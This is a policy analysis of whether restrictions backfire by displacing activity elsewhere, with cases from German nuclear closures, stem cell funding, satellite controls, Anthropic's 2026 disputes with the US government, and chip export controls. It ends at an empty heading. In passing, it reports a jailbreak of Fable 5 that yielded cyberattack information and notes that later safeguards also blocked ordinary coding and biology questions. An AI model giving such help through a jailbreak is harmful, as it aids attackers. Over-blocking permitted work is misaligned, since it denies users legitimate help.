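Fossil fuels in Germany replaced about 81% of the lost output and caused about 1,140 extra deaths a year. Carbon dioxide emissions from the power sector rose by 13%.

The model holds electricity demand and renewable output fixed, so it assumes other sources replaced every unit of lost nuclear power. But the closures may have encouraged Germany to build wind and solar farms faster. Jarvis and colleagues tested a generous estimate of this effect, an extra 30 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity a year by 2017. Fossil plants then produced about 5 terawatt-hours a year less than in the main estimate, which lowers their share of the replacement to roughly 72%, and damage from air pollution was only an eighth lower.

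The number of deaths is less certain than the amount of coal. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, gave 493 deaths a year. In *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimate 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, or fewer than 500 a year if spread over 2011 to 2023. Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that the extra reliance on coal lasted through 2019, even allowing for faster investment in renewables.

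Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost of the nuclear phase-out, including climate damage and more expensive electricity, at about $12 billion a year. If the closures brought the end of nuclear power forward from 2032 to 2022, the cost would add up to about $250 billion. The highest estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident are around $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even only if the reactors, had they stayed open, had a one-in-three chance of causing an accident on that scale. Even if we count only deaths from the added air pollution, and use the lower estimate of 493 a year, the chance would have to be above 10%.

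The real chance was probably much smaller. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate of a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its share of that risk over 21 years was about 1% or less.

The phase-out did reduce the risk of a nuclear accident. It backfired only if its purpose was to protect people from the dangers of producing electricity in general. Voters may have seen its purpose more narrowly. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests this is partly because people can easily trace the harm from a nuclear accident to a reactor but struggle to trace a death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. A measure can therefore do more harm than good for years without losing public support.

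### Stem cell research

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines, so that taxpayers would not pay for the destruction of more embryos. Scientists could still use private money, and Furman, Murray and Stern point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy also allowed the first federal funding for the field.

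Furman and colleagues used papers and citations to compare changes in this field with changes in research that the policy did not affect. According to the think tank ITIF (2012), they found that US output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. They attribute the recovery after 2003 to researchers at elite US institutions and to those who worked with international partners. Scientists with access to other money or to foreign laboratories found ways around the limit, while others had fewer options.

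These figures do not give a displacement rate. Suppose that, without the policy, the United States would have published 100 papers and other countries a combined 100. If the policy cut US output to 60 and nobody abroad published anything extra, displacement would be zero, but the US share would still fall from 50% to 37.5%. If foreign laboratories published 40 more papers because of the policy, displacement would be 100% and the US share would fall to 30%. Because the share falls in both cases, measuring displacement requires an estimate of how much other countries would have published without the policy.

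It is also unclear whether the research that moved was more harmful by the policy's own standard, because publication records do not show how many embryos each laboratory destroyed. A foreign laboratory might have created new cell lines that an American one could not create with federal money, or it might have worked under its own country's strict rules.

### Satellite export controls

In the 1990s, American companies often used Chinese rockets to launch commercial satellites. American engineers helped investigate several failed launches, and members of Congress worried that this had also helped China improve its missiles. From March 1999, a new law treated commercial communications satellites as munitions, and exporters needed a State Department licence even for many individual parts.

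In the following years, the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from well over half to less than half. European manufacturers gained sales, and one of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised satellites with no controlled American parts, which China could launch without American approval. A law that took effect in 2013 allowed the government to relax the controls, but the restrictions on launches in China remained.

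Part of the American loss would have happened without the controls. The market for satellites shrank when the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers were already becoming stronger. As with stem cells, a displacement rate cannot be calculated from the change in market share.

The European manufacturers were willing to use Chinese rockets, which Congress saw as a risk. But a satellite without American parts gave China no new access to American technology, so the controls could still achieve their main aim while American companies lost customers. Whether the controls backfired depends on two things that sales figures can't show: how much the new suppliers taught China's rocket engineers, and how much the lost revenue weakened an industry that the US military also relied on.

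### What makes displacement larger

Displacement is high when a substitute is ready. Germany's coal plants were already feeding the same grid as the reactors and had spare capacity, so customers did not have to do anything to switch. Emissions also leak through electricity trade in the United States, where a state that limits emissions can import power from a neighbour that does not. A review of studies, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, finds evidence of leakage through this trade but mixed evidence for ordinary goods.

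How much activity moves also depends on how easily the people and equipment can move. A company cannot ship a cement works abroad, and Umweltbundesamt gives the difficulty of relocating factories as one reason why climate costs do not quickly drive production to other countries. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of German multinationals in which the carbon market encouraged investment abroad, but mainly among a small group of companies with less invested in heavy equipment. Some stem cell researchers could keep working simply by finding a partner in another country.

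Activity has more places to move when a restriction covers fewer countries. The Kyoto Protocol left out the countries where heavy industry was growing fastest. In the reviewed simulations, leakage is typically lower when a policy covers more of the world's emissions and when governments add measures to prevent leakage.

The form of a restriction can matter as much as its reach. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD study of 49 countries from 2000 to 2020, finds that carbon taxes and permit markets increase the carbon in imports, while support for cleaner technology and policies that do not work through prices tend to reduce it. One likely reason is that a tax makes production at home more expensive, which gives companies a reason to move abroad that a subsidy for cleaner equipment does not.

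### How AI differs

Some parts of AI are very hard to move, while others are very easy. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build, so a developer that loses access to these chips cannot quickly buy equivalent ones elsewhere. Data centres are also hard to move because they are large buildings that need a great deal of electricity. In the short run, then, restrictions on chips should cause less displacement than closing a reactor on a connected grid. Over a longer period they may encourage new suppliers, and whether they will is the main dispute about US chip controls on China.

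A finished model is easier to replace. It is a computer file, and its owner can serve customers anywhere over the internet. Many business customers can switch to another company's model with a small software change. If one developer withdraws a model and its rivals have enough computing power, they may take over a large part of the demand within days, much as coal plants took over from reactors. An open-weight model is even harder to restrict, because anyone who has downloaded it can copy it and a later ban cannot remove every copy.

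Researchers fall somewhere between chips and models in how easily they can move. They can go abroad or collaborate remotely, as the stem cell scientists did, but those who leave a restricted country still need an employer with a large budget and thousands of chips to train a leading AI model.

The more activity moves, the less dangerous the recipient has to be for a measure to backfire. If only 14% of restricted AI work moved, the recipient would have to create about seven times as much risk per unit of work. At the 81% seen in Germany, 1.2 times would be enough. A limit on who may use a particular model could therefore backfire even if the alternative supplier were only slightly less careful, while a limit on scarce chips would backfire only if the recipient were much riskier.

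The industrial cases are a poor guide to that difference in risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever a factory emits it, and engineers can measure the pollution from a coal plant. The danger of an AI model depends on its developer's precautions and its capability. A customer who loses access to a leading model may switch to a less capable one from a less careful company, and that model may be safer because it is less capable.

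## Where customers went when Anthropic's models were barred in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice cut customers off from Anthropic's Claude models. In February the Pentagon blacklisted the company for insisting on two limits to military use. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from its two newest models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all customers. Rivals were ready to take the customers both times. Several companies publish figures on which AI models businesses use and pay for.

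### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Pentagon's latest wording, according to AP's *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026).

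The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the company a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (2026).

Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic at all. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

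Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March a judge temporarily blocked the designation as "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", though Semafor noted that the Pentagon could still choose other contractors. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

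An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Even after a court ruled against the Pentagon, Undersecretary Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

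### How OpenAI's terms compared

Whether the work went to a less cautious supplier depends largely on whether OpenAI accepted weaker limits than Anthropic wanted. Neither company's full terms are public. The table compares what Anthropic asked for with the parts of its contract that OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's published terms |
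|---|---|---|
| General use | All lawful purposes, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from 2 March, no deliberate surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons, even if lawful | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
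| Enforcement | Explicit contract terms | Contract terms, plus OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only access and security-cleared staff |

Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, examined the first version of OpenAI's contract in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). She concluded that it gave OpenAI no free-standing right to forbid a lawful use, the right Anthropic had wanted. The lack of this right matters most for weapons. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says its contract locks in the rules as they stood when it signed. The published text cites a dated version of the main directive on autonomous weapons, but Tillipman points out that this does not settle whether the rules are locked in without the rest of the contract.

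The two positions on surveillance moved closer within days. On 1 March, Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the contract covered only private information. Fortune (2026) noted that US agencies can lawfully buy commercial data about Americans. On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording that rules out deliberate surveillance using such data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The ban covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so the two sides could still disagree about what it forbids.

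OpenAI may have stronger means of enforcement. It runs the models on cloud servers and says it controls the filters, so it could block a use without going to court. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal does not allow. However, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making. Tillipman adds that nobody outside the deal knows which clause takes precedence if a filter blocks a lawful use. The Intercept (2026) points out that the public has to take OpenAI's word for its safeguards.

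In its written terms, OpenAI accepted a weaker limit on weapons than Anthropic's and, after 2 March, a fairly similar one on surveillance. OpenAI's technical controls could compensate for the differences, but outsiders cannot check those controls.

### Whether Anthropic's refusal backfired

Anthropic's refusal was a safety measure meant to keep AI out of two military uses. The Pentagon could move its classified work, and the revenue from it, to other companies. OpenAI would not tell Bloomberg whether it was replacing Anthropic's services, and there is no published figure for how much moved. The share may well have been high, since Elon Musk's company xAI also had a deal for classified work.

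But if Anthropic had agreed, the military would have had Claude for all lawful purposes, with neither exception. OpenAI's published terms are no looser than that and in places stricter. So the refusal increased the risk only if Anthropic would have policed its models more strictly under the Pentagon's terms than OpenAI does.

The refusal looks worse if a compromise was possible. According to Bloomberg's source, the Pentagon had offered to include some of Anthropic's wording, but Anthropic thought the military could still set the limits aside. Amodei described talks in early March as productive. A quieter negotiation might have won firmer limits than OpenAI's, though the Pentagon's reaction makes that doubtful.

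Public criticism may also have improved OpenAI's terms. Users and journalists objected to the deal, and the stricter surveillance clause followed three days after the announcement. OpenAI's only stated reason is that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. If the criticism prompted the change, Anthropic achieved a little of its aim through a competitor's contract by refusing.

Tillipman worries that if a company can be blacklisted for negotiating hard, others will have good reason to accept whatever the government asks in future contracts. That harm would come from the punishment rather than the refusal, but a developer deciding whether to refuse still has to take it into account.

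### Customers who moved towards Anthropic

Many consumers sided with Anthropic. Its Claude app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300%. That would be about four times the usual number, but we can't tell how many users left without knowing the usual number.

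Businesses also kept buying from Anthropic. Ramp, an expense-management company, tracks which AI services its US business customers pay for. In the first quarter of 2026, the share of these customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 30.6%, while OpenAI's share fell from 36.8% to 35.2%, according to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026). In April Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time, by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

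The dispute cannot explain all of that growth, because two-thirds of the quarter had passed before the blacklisting. But there is no sign that it drove commercial customers away. The contract Anthropic lost by refusing a customer on safety grounds was small for a company that expected at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026. Anthropic did not lose capital overall either. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and at $965 billion in a later funding round.

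### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second episode began on the evening of 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was built on Mythos 5, which had powerful hacking abilities, and had safeguards that were supposed to keep users away from them. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting off both models for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

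Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked only in a narrow case and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could give the same help.

Some observers saw the order as further punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own models as dangerous.

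Some evidence suggests that officials were genuinely worried. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that one official told Axios the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to delay the models, and wanted them locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, which would be odd if the only aim was to hurt Anthropic. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon's blacklisting, not this order. The government could also have had both motives.

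On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the problem Amazon had found, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, and users complained that the new safeguards also blocked ordinary coding and biology questions.

### A voluntary framework or a licensing system

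On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before release. By its own terms, the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government created a licensing system anyway. After the government had forced two models off the market, no developer could safely treat its requests as optional. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and it delayed the broad launch until officials approved it in July. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

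The restrictions largely had the effect of a licensing system, since two leading developers could not offer their best models freely until officials were satisfied. But a normal licensing law specifies the tests developers must pass and lets them appeal to a court. Transformer criticized the decision in this case for coming after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

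An unpredictable system could backfire in two ways. Customers may prefer models that no government can switch off, including open-weight ones with few safeguards. Developers may also disclose less about their models' dangerous abilities if they think disclosure invites a ban. The second effect is speculative, and there is slight evidence against it, since OpenAI showed officials what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it.

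### Did users move to Chinese models?

Many commentators thought the withdrawal of Fable 5 would help Chinese AI companies. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes one analyst who called the withdrawal "a great move for China". Within days, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 and advertised it as something no one could suddenly take away. The company's shares rose more than 30% in a day, though they had already risen more than 800% since January.

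The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send work to models from many companies. It measures usage in tokens, which are short pieces of text. In the first two weeks of June, four of its five most popular models were Chinese, and among the top 20, Chinese models handled twice as many tokens as American ones. Sureka's *Washington export curbs on Anthropic models lift competitive pressure from Chinese AI* cites these figures from the *Financial Times*. But the order came on the evening of 12 June, so the figures mostly cover usage before it.

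Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter months before June. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) puts their share of tokens at 61% in February. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* puts it at 30% to 46% since early February, up from an average of 11% in 2025. The figures probably differ because the two reports count different sets of models or users.

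Weekly figures are a better test. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) grouped OpenRouter's traffic by company and concluded that GLM had taken some of Anthropic's share. The table rearranges the post's numbers.

| Share of OpenRouter tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
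| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| Everyone else | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Anthropic's share fell about three percentage points from the week of Fable's launch, or one and a half from the week before. GLM gained far more than that, but the other four Chinese companies together lost even more, so the combined share of all five fell from 66.8% in the first week to 65.8% in the last. Even if every company in the bottom row were Chinese, the Chinese total would have risen by less than four points over the month.

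Anthropic's traffic rose in absolute terms, from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 5.6 trillion in the last, when Fable 5 was unavailable. Many customers probably went back to Anthropic's older models. GLM-5.2 was a new, cheap and capable model, so it would have attracted users even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who switch models easily, and token counts give cheap models as much weight as expensive ones. Data from Vercel and Ramp are useful because they cover spending. Vercel runs a service similar to OpenRouter, and Ramp counts the businesses that pay each company. The figures come from their monthly reports, including Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026).

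| Measure | Before | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending (Vercel) | 65% (May) | 61% | 65% |
| Open-weight share of tokens (Vercel) | 11% (April) | 29% | 36% |
| Open-weight share of spending (Vercel) | Under 4% (April) | Under 4% | 8.6% |
| US businesses paying Anthropic (Ramp) | 41.0% (May) | 42.4% | 43.5% |
| US businesses paying OpenAI (Ramp) | 39.6% (May) | 39.5% | 39.7% |
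| US businesses paying for platforms that host many models (Ramp) | 4.5% (January) | 5.8% | 6.1% |

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel dipped while Fable 5 was unavailable and then recovered, but it had been similarly low in April, at about 61%, so the dip may be ordinary variation. Open-weight models gained share steadily before, during and after the order, largely from Google. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, as developers moved high-volume work to the Chinese company DeepSeek.

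Ramp found that 93% of the businesses using multi-model platforms also paid Anthropic. These businesses seem to have been adding cheap models for some tasks rather than leaving Anthropic. But Ramp covers only US businesses, and foreign customers had more reason to worry about losing access again.

Some customers may have gone to OpenAI. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on payments with Slash's cards, shows Anthropic's share of AI spending rising from 48% in June to 68% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 30%. This is consistent with customers switching to OpenAI during the ban and then returning. But Slash warns that occasional large payments make its figures volatile, and Ramp's much larger sample shows no such swing.

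Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned, its daily traffic on Vercel went back almost exactly to its earlier level, though nine in ten of the teams using it were new. This suggests that the order had a lasting effect, perhaps because the early users had found something else. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days before the order, and a full month would naturally bring in many teams that had not tried it then.

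### Why American companies adopt Chinese models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They attributed that use to low cost, the freedom to customise the models, and performance close to the best American systems. The committees had opened their investigation in April, two months before the Fable order, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

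Airbnb, for example, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The food-delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Neither company paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures like Ramp's and Vercel's leave out some of this use.

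The price difference is large enough to explain most of the shift. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens. Reported prices for DeepSeek's V4 Pro range from $0.87 to $3.48, at most about a fourteenth as much. Before the order, the start-up Lindy had already moved all of its work from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive said saved millions. In August the information company Thomson Reuters announced that a model it had built from Qwen would take over document-review work from Claude. The company's chief technology officer also stressed cost, as Nolan reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

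Demand for Fable 5 after its return also points to price. In July it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes to its cost. If the ban had been the main reason customers moved to Chinese models, they should have started returning once it ended, but Chinese models handled about 60% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

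Restriction probably played a smaller part. Companies value open-weight models partly because they control them, and the Fable order showed them what can happen without that control. But none of the companies named here cited the order as its reason for switching. The committees also warn that these models will be hard to remove later. DoorDash estimated that replacing one would take six months.

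### Whether the June order backfired

The order was meant to keep Fable's hacking abilities away from people who might misuse them. The usage data suggest that the order moved little work to Chinese developers, and most of that work was probably routine coding, which carried little risk of misuse. Its effect on misuse therefore depends on what would-be attackers did, which usage data cannot show.

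A determined attacker could have used another model. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 and others gave the same help, the order withheld very little. GLM-5.2 was a riskier alternative in one way, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. But the best Chinese models were still months behind the leading American ones, so an attacker who switched to one would usually have lost some of the ability that had alarmed officials. Meanwhile, Anthropic fixed the specific weakness that Amazon had found. Over those three weeks, the order most likely reduced the risk slightly or had no effect.

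Foreign governments' choices could change that conclusion over a longer period. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that governments and companies would explore models from outside the United States, including capable Chinese ones. The founder of a South Korean AI company called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible, but Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI. Contracts and national AI programmes take years to develop, so the monthly figures from the summer of 2026 cannot show how many governments will choose less careful suppliers because of what happened in June.

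## Whether chip export controls sped up Chinese AI

American restrictions on AI chips have lasted more than four years, compared with less than three weeks for the US order against Anthropic's newest models. Four years is long enough for Chinese companies to find other suppliers, build their own chips and learn to train models with less computing power. Critics think the restrictions have left China's AI industry stronger than it would otherwise have been.

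### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods companies need a licence to export. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) identifies four waves of controls on sales of chip technology to China. In June 2020 BIS widened licensing for goods with military uses. In August 2022 the government restricted AI chips, particularly those of the American designer Nvidia, and in October it added other advanced computing products and chipmaking equipment. It tightened these rules in November 2023. The controls also apply to many foreign companies, because a manufacturer that uses American technology may need an American licence to sell to China.

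The US has sometimes loosened its chip export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It also approved exports of Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip to China, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

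Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

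The main purpose of the export controls is national security. BIS (2026) said the new rule would stop Chinese and other restricted customers from using remote access to get around existing limits on chip shipments. Some supporters, such as Bessent, also defend the American lead in AI on safety grounds.

### The case that the controls backfired

Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei, the Chinese company that designs Ascend AI chips, because Nvidia's chips were faster and came with better software. When the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, Huawei gained customers and revenue, and thousands of engineers now had a reason to make its chips work. The shortage also forced Chinese laboratories to train good models with fewer chips, and to publish the weights so that people could run the models on their own hardware. The United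 States lost sales, and with them the influence that comes from supplying chips others depend on. Lifting the controls later would not undo any of this, since Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned.

Critics have made different parts of this argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a January 2025 Brookings Institution article that said the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress because engineers learn to use computing power more efficiently. It also cites three researchers at the think tank CSIS, who warned that Chinese firms would redesign their products to avoid American parts and that American firms would lose revenue that pays for research. The technology analyst Dan Wang has said that the restrictions have, on balance, accelerated innovation in China. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) points to the Chinese company Tencent's use of H20s,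 a weaker Nvidia chip that the rules then allowed, to build its Hunyuan-Large model.

Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided to make its own chips long before 2022. Its national plan for integrated circuits dates from 2014 and its Made in China 2025 programme from 2015. They also say that computing power is still what Chinese developers lack most. A laboratory that uses each chip more efficiently will still do better with more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's much larger stock of chips mattered more.

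The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "the controls sped up Chinese AI" can mean that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking or the development of Chinese models. Many people also take it to mean that the controls raised the risk to the world, which would not follow from either claim.

### Chinese chipmaking

The best evidence that controls can stimulate research comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain goods with military uses. BIS had proposed controls on 77 types of product but dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the ones BIS dropped.

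The restricted firms' imports of these products from the United States fell by about 90%, and their imports from all countries by 55%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The firms spent 49% more on research and development than they otherwise would have, and filed 41% more patent applications. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those products.

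The comparison is good but imperfect. BIS chose which products to drop partly by whether other countries also sold them, so the firms in the comparison group may have had less need to innovate. Patents measure effort better than success, since a firm can patent a component that is worse than the import it replaces. Sanctions can also reduce invention, for example by ending Chinese firms' work with American inventors.

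Export controls can make firms do more research but also shrink them. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied 149 companies on the Entity List, a BIS list of organisations that need a licence for almost anything American. Listing reduced their revenue by 58%, their workforce by 33% and their assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on their solvency. The true losses may be smaller, because the data could not show whether a listed company had moved business to a new, unlisted one. The companies had about 640 employees on average, so the results are a poor guide to how listing affects a company as large as Huawei.

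Huawei has grown. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. CSIS cites a projection that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. As with stem cell research, however, market share can mislead, because the Chinese share would rise if Nvidia sold less in China, even if Huawei made no more chips.

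Total computing power is a better measure. Researchers express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same work. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates the site's power supply from the cooling equipment on the buildings, and then how many chips that power could run. The central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the central estimate.

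Chinese companies probably get more computing power by renting it abroad than Huawei produces in a year. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a *South China Morning Post* story, puts the rented amount at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. It also reported a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, made before the November rule.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
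|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chinese companies' rented capacity abroad, 2026 | About 1 million |
| Nvidia's production in 2026 | 23 million |

Huawei is limited by supply, mainly of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 used processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese memory. The controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Epoch AI expects that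 difference to last until at least 2030.

Export controls have not kept chipmaking equipment out of China. Bonnet and colleagues found that American chip exports to China fell by 21%, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. Equipment exports from the European Union more than doubled. American equipment exports did not fall significantly, so much of the increase looks like extra buying by Chinese factories that feared tighter rules, rather than sales shifting from American to foreign firms. The machines can help China make more older types of chip, for which it already has about half the world's capacity, but they have not given SMIC the most advanced processes.

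By a rough calculation, Huawei has replaced less than a third of the computing power China lost to the controls. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so that is roughly three million H100-equivalents. If China would have bought that many without the controls, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would replace 29% of the loss, and adding all the rented capacity would bring the figure to about 63%. These figures assume that without the controls Huawei would have made no AI chips and Chinese companies would have rented no capacity. Both assumptions are generous to the critics, since Huawei was making AI chips before 2022 and Chinese companies would have rented some capacity anyway.

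The controls therefore probably sped up the effort to replace American chips, by giving Huawei a protected market and its suppliers a reason to invest, but they also limited what that effort could produce. For advanced AI chips, the second effect has been larger so far. That might change because Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to get around the limits of its factories, though Epoch AI does not expect the first Ascend chip made this way until 2030.

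### Chinese AI models

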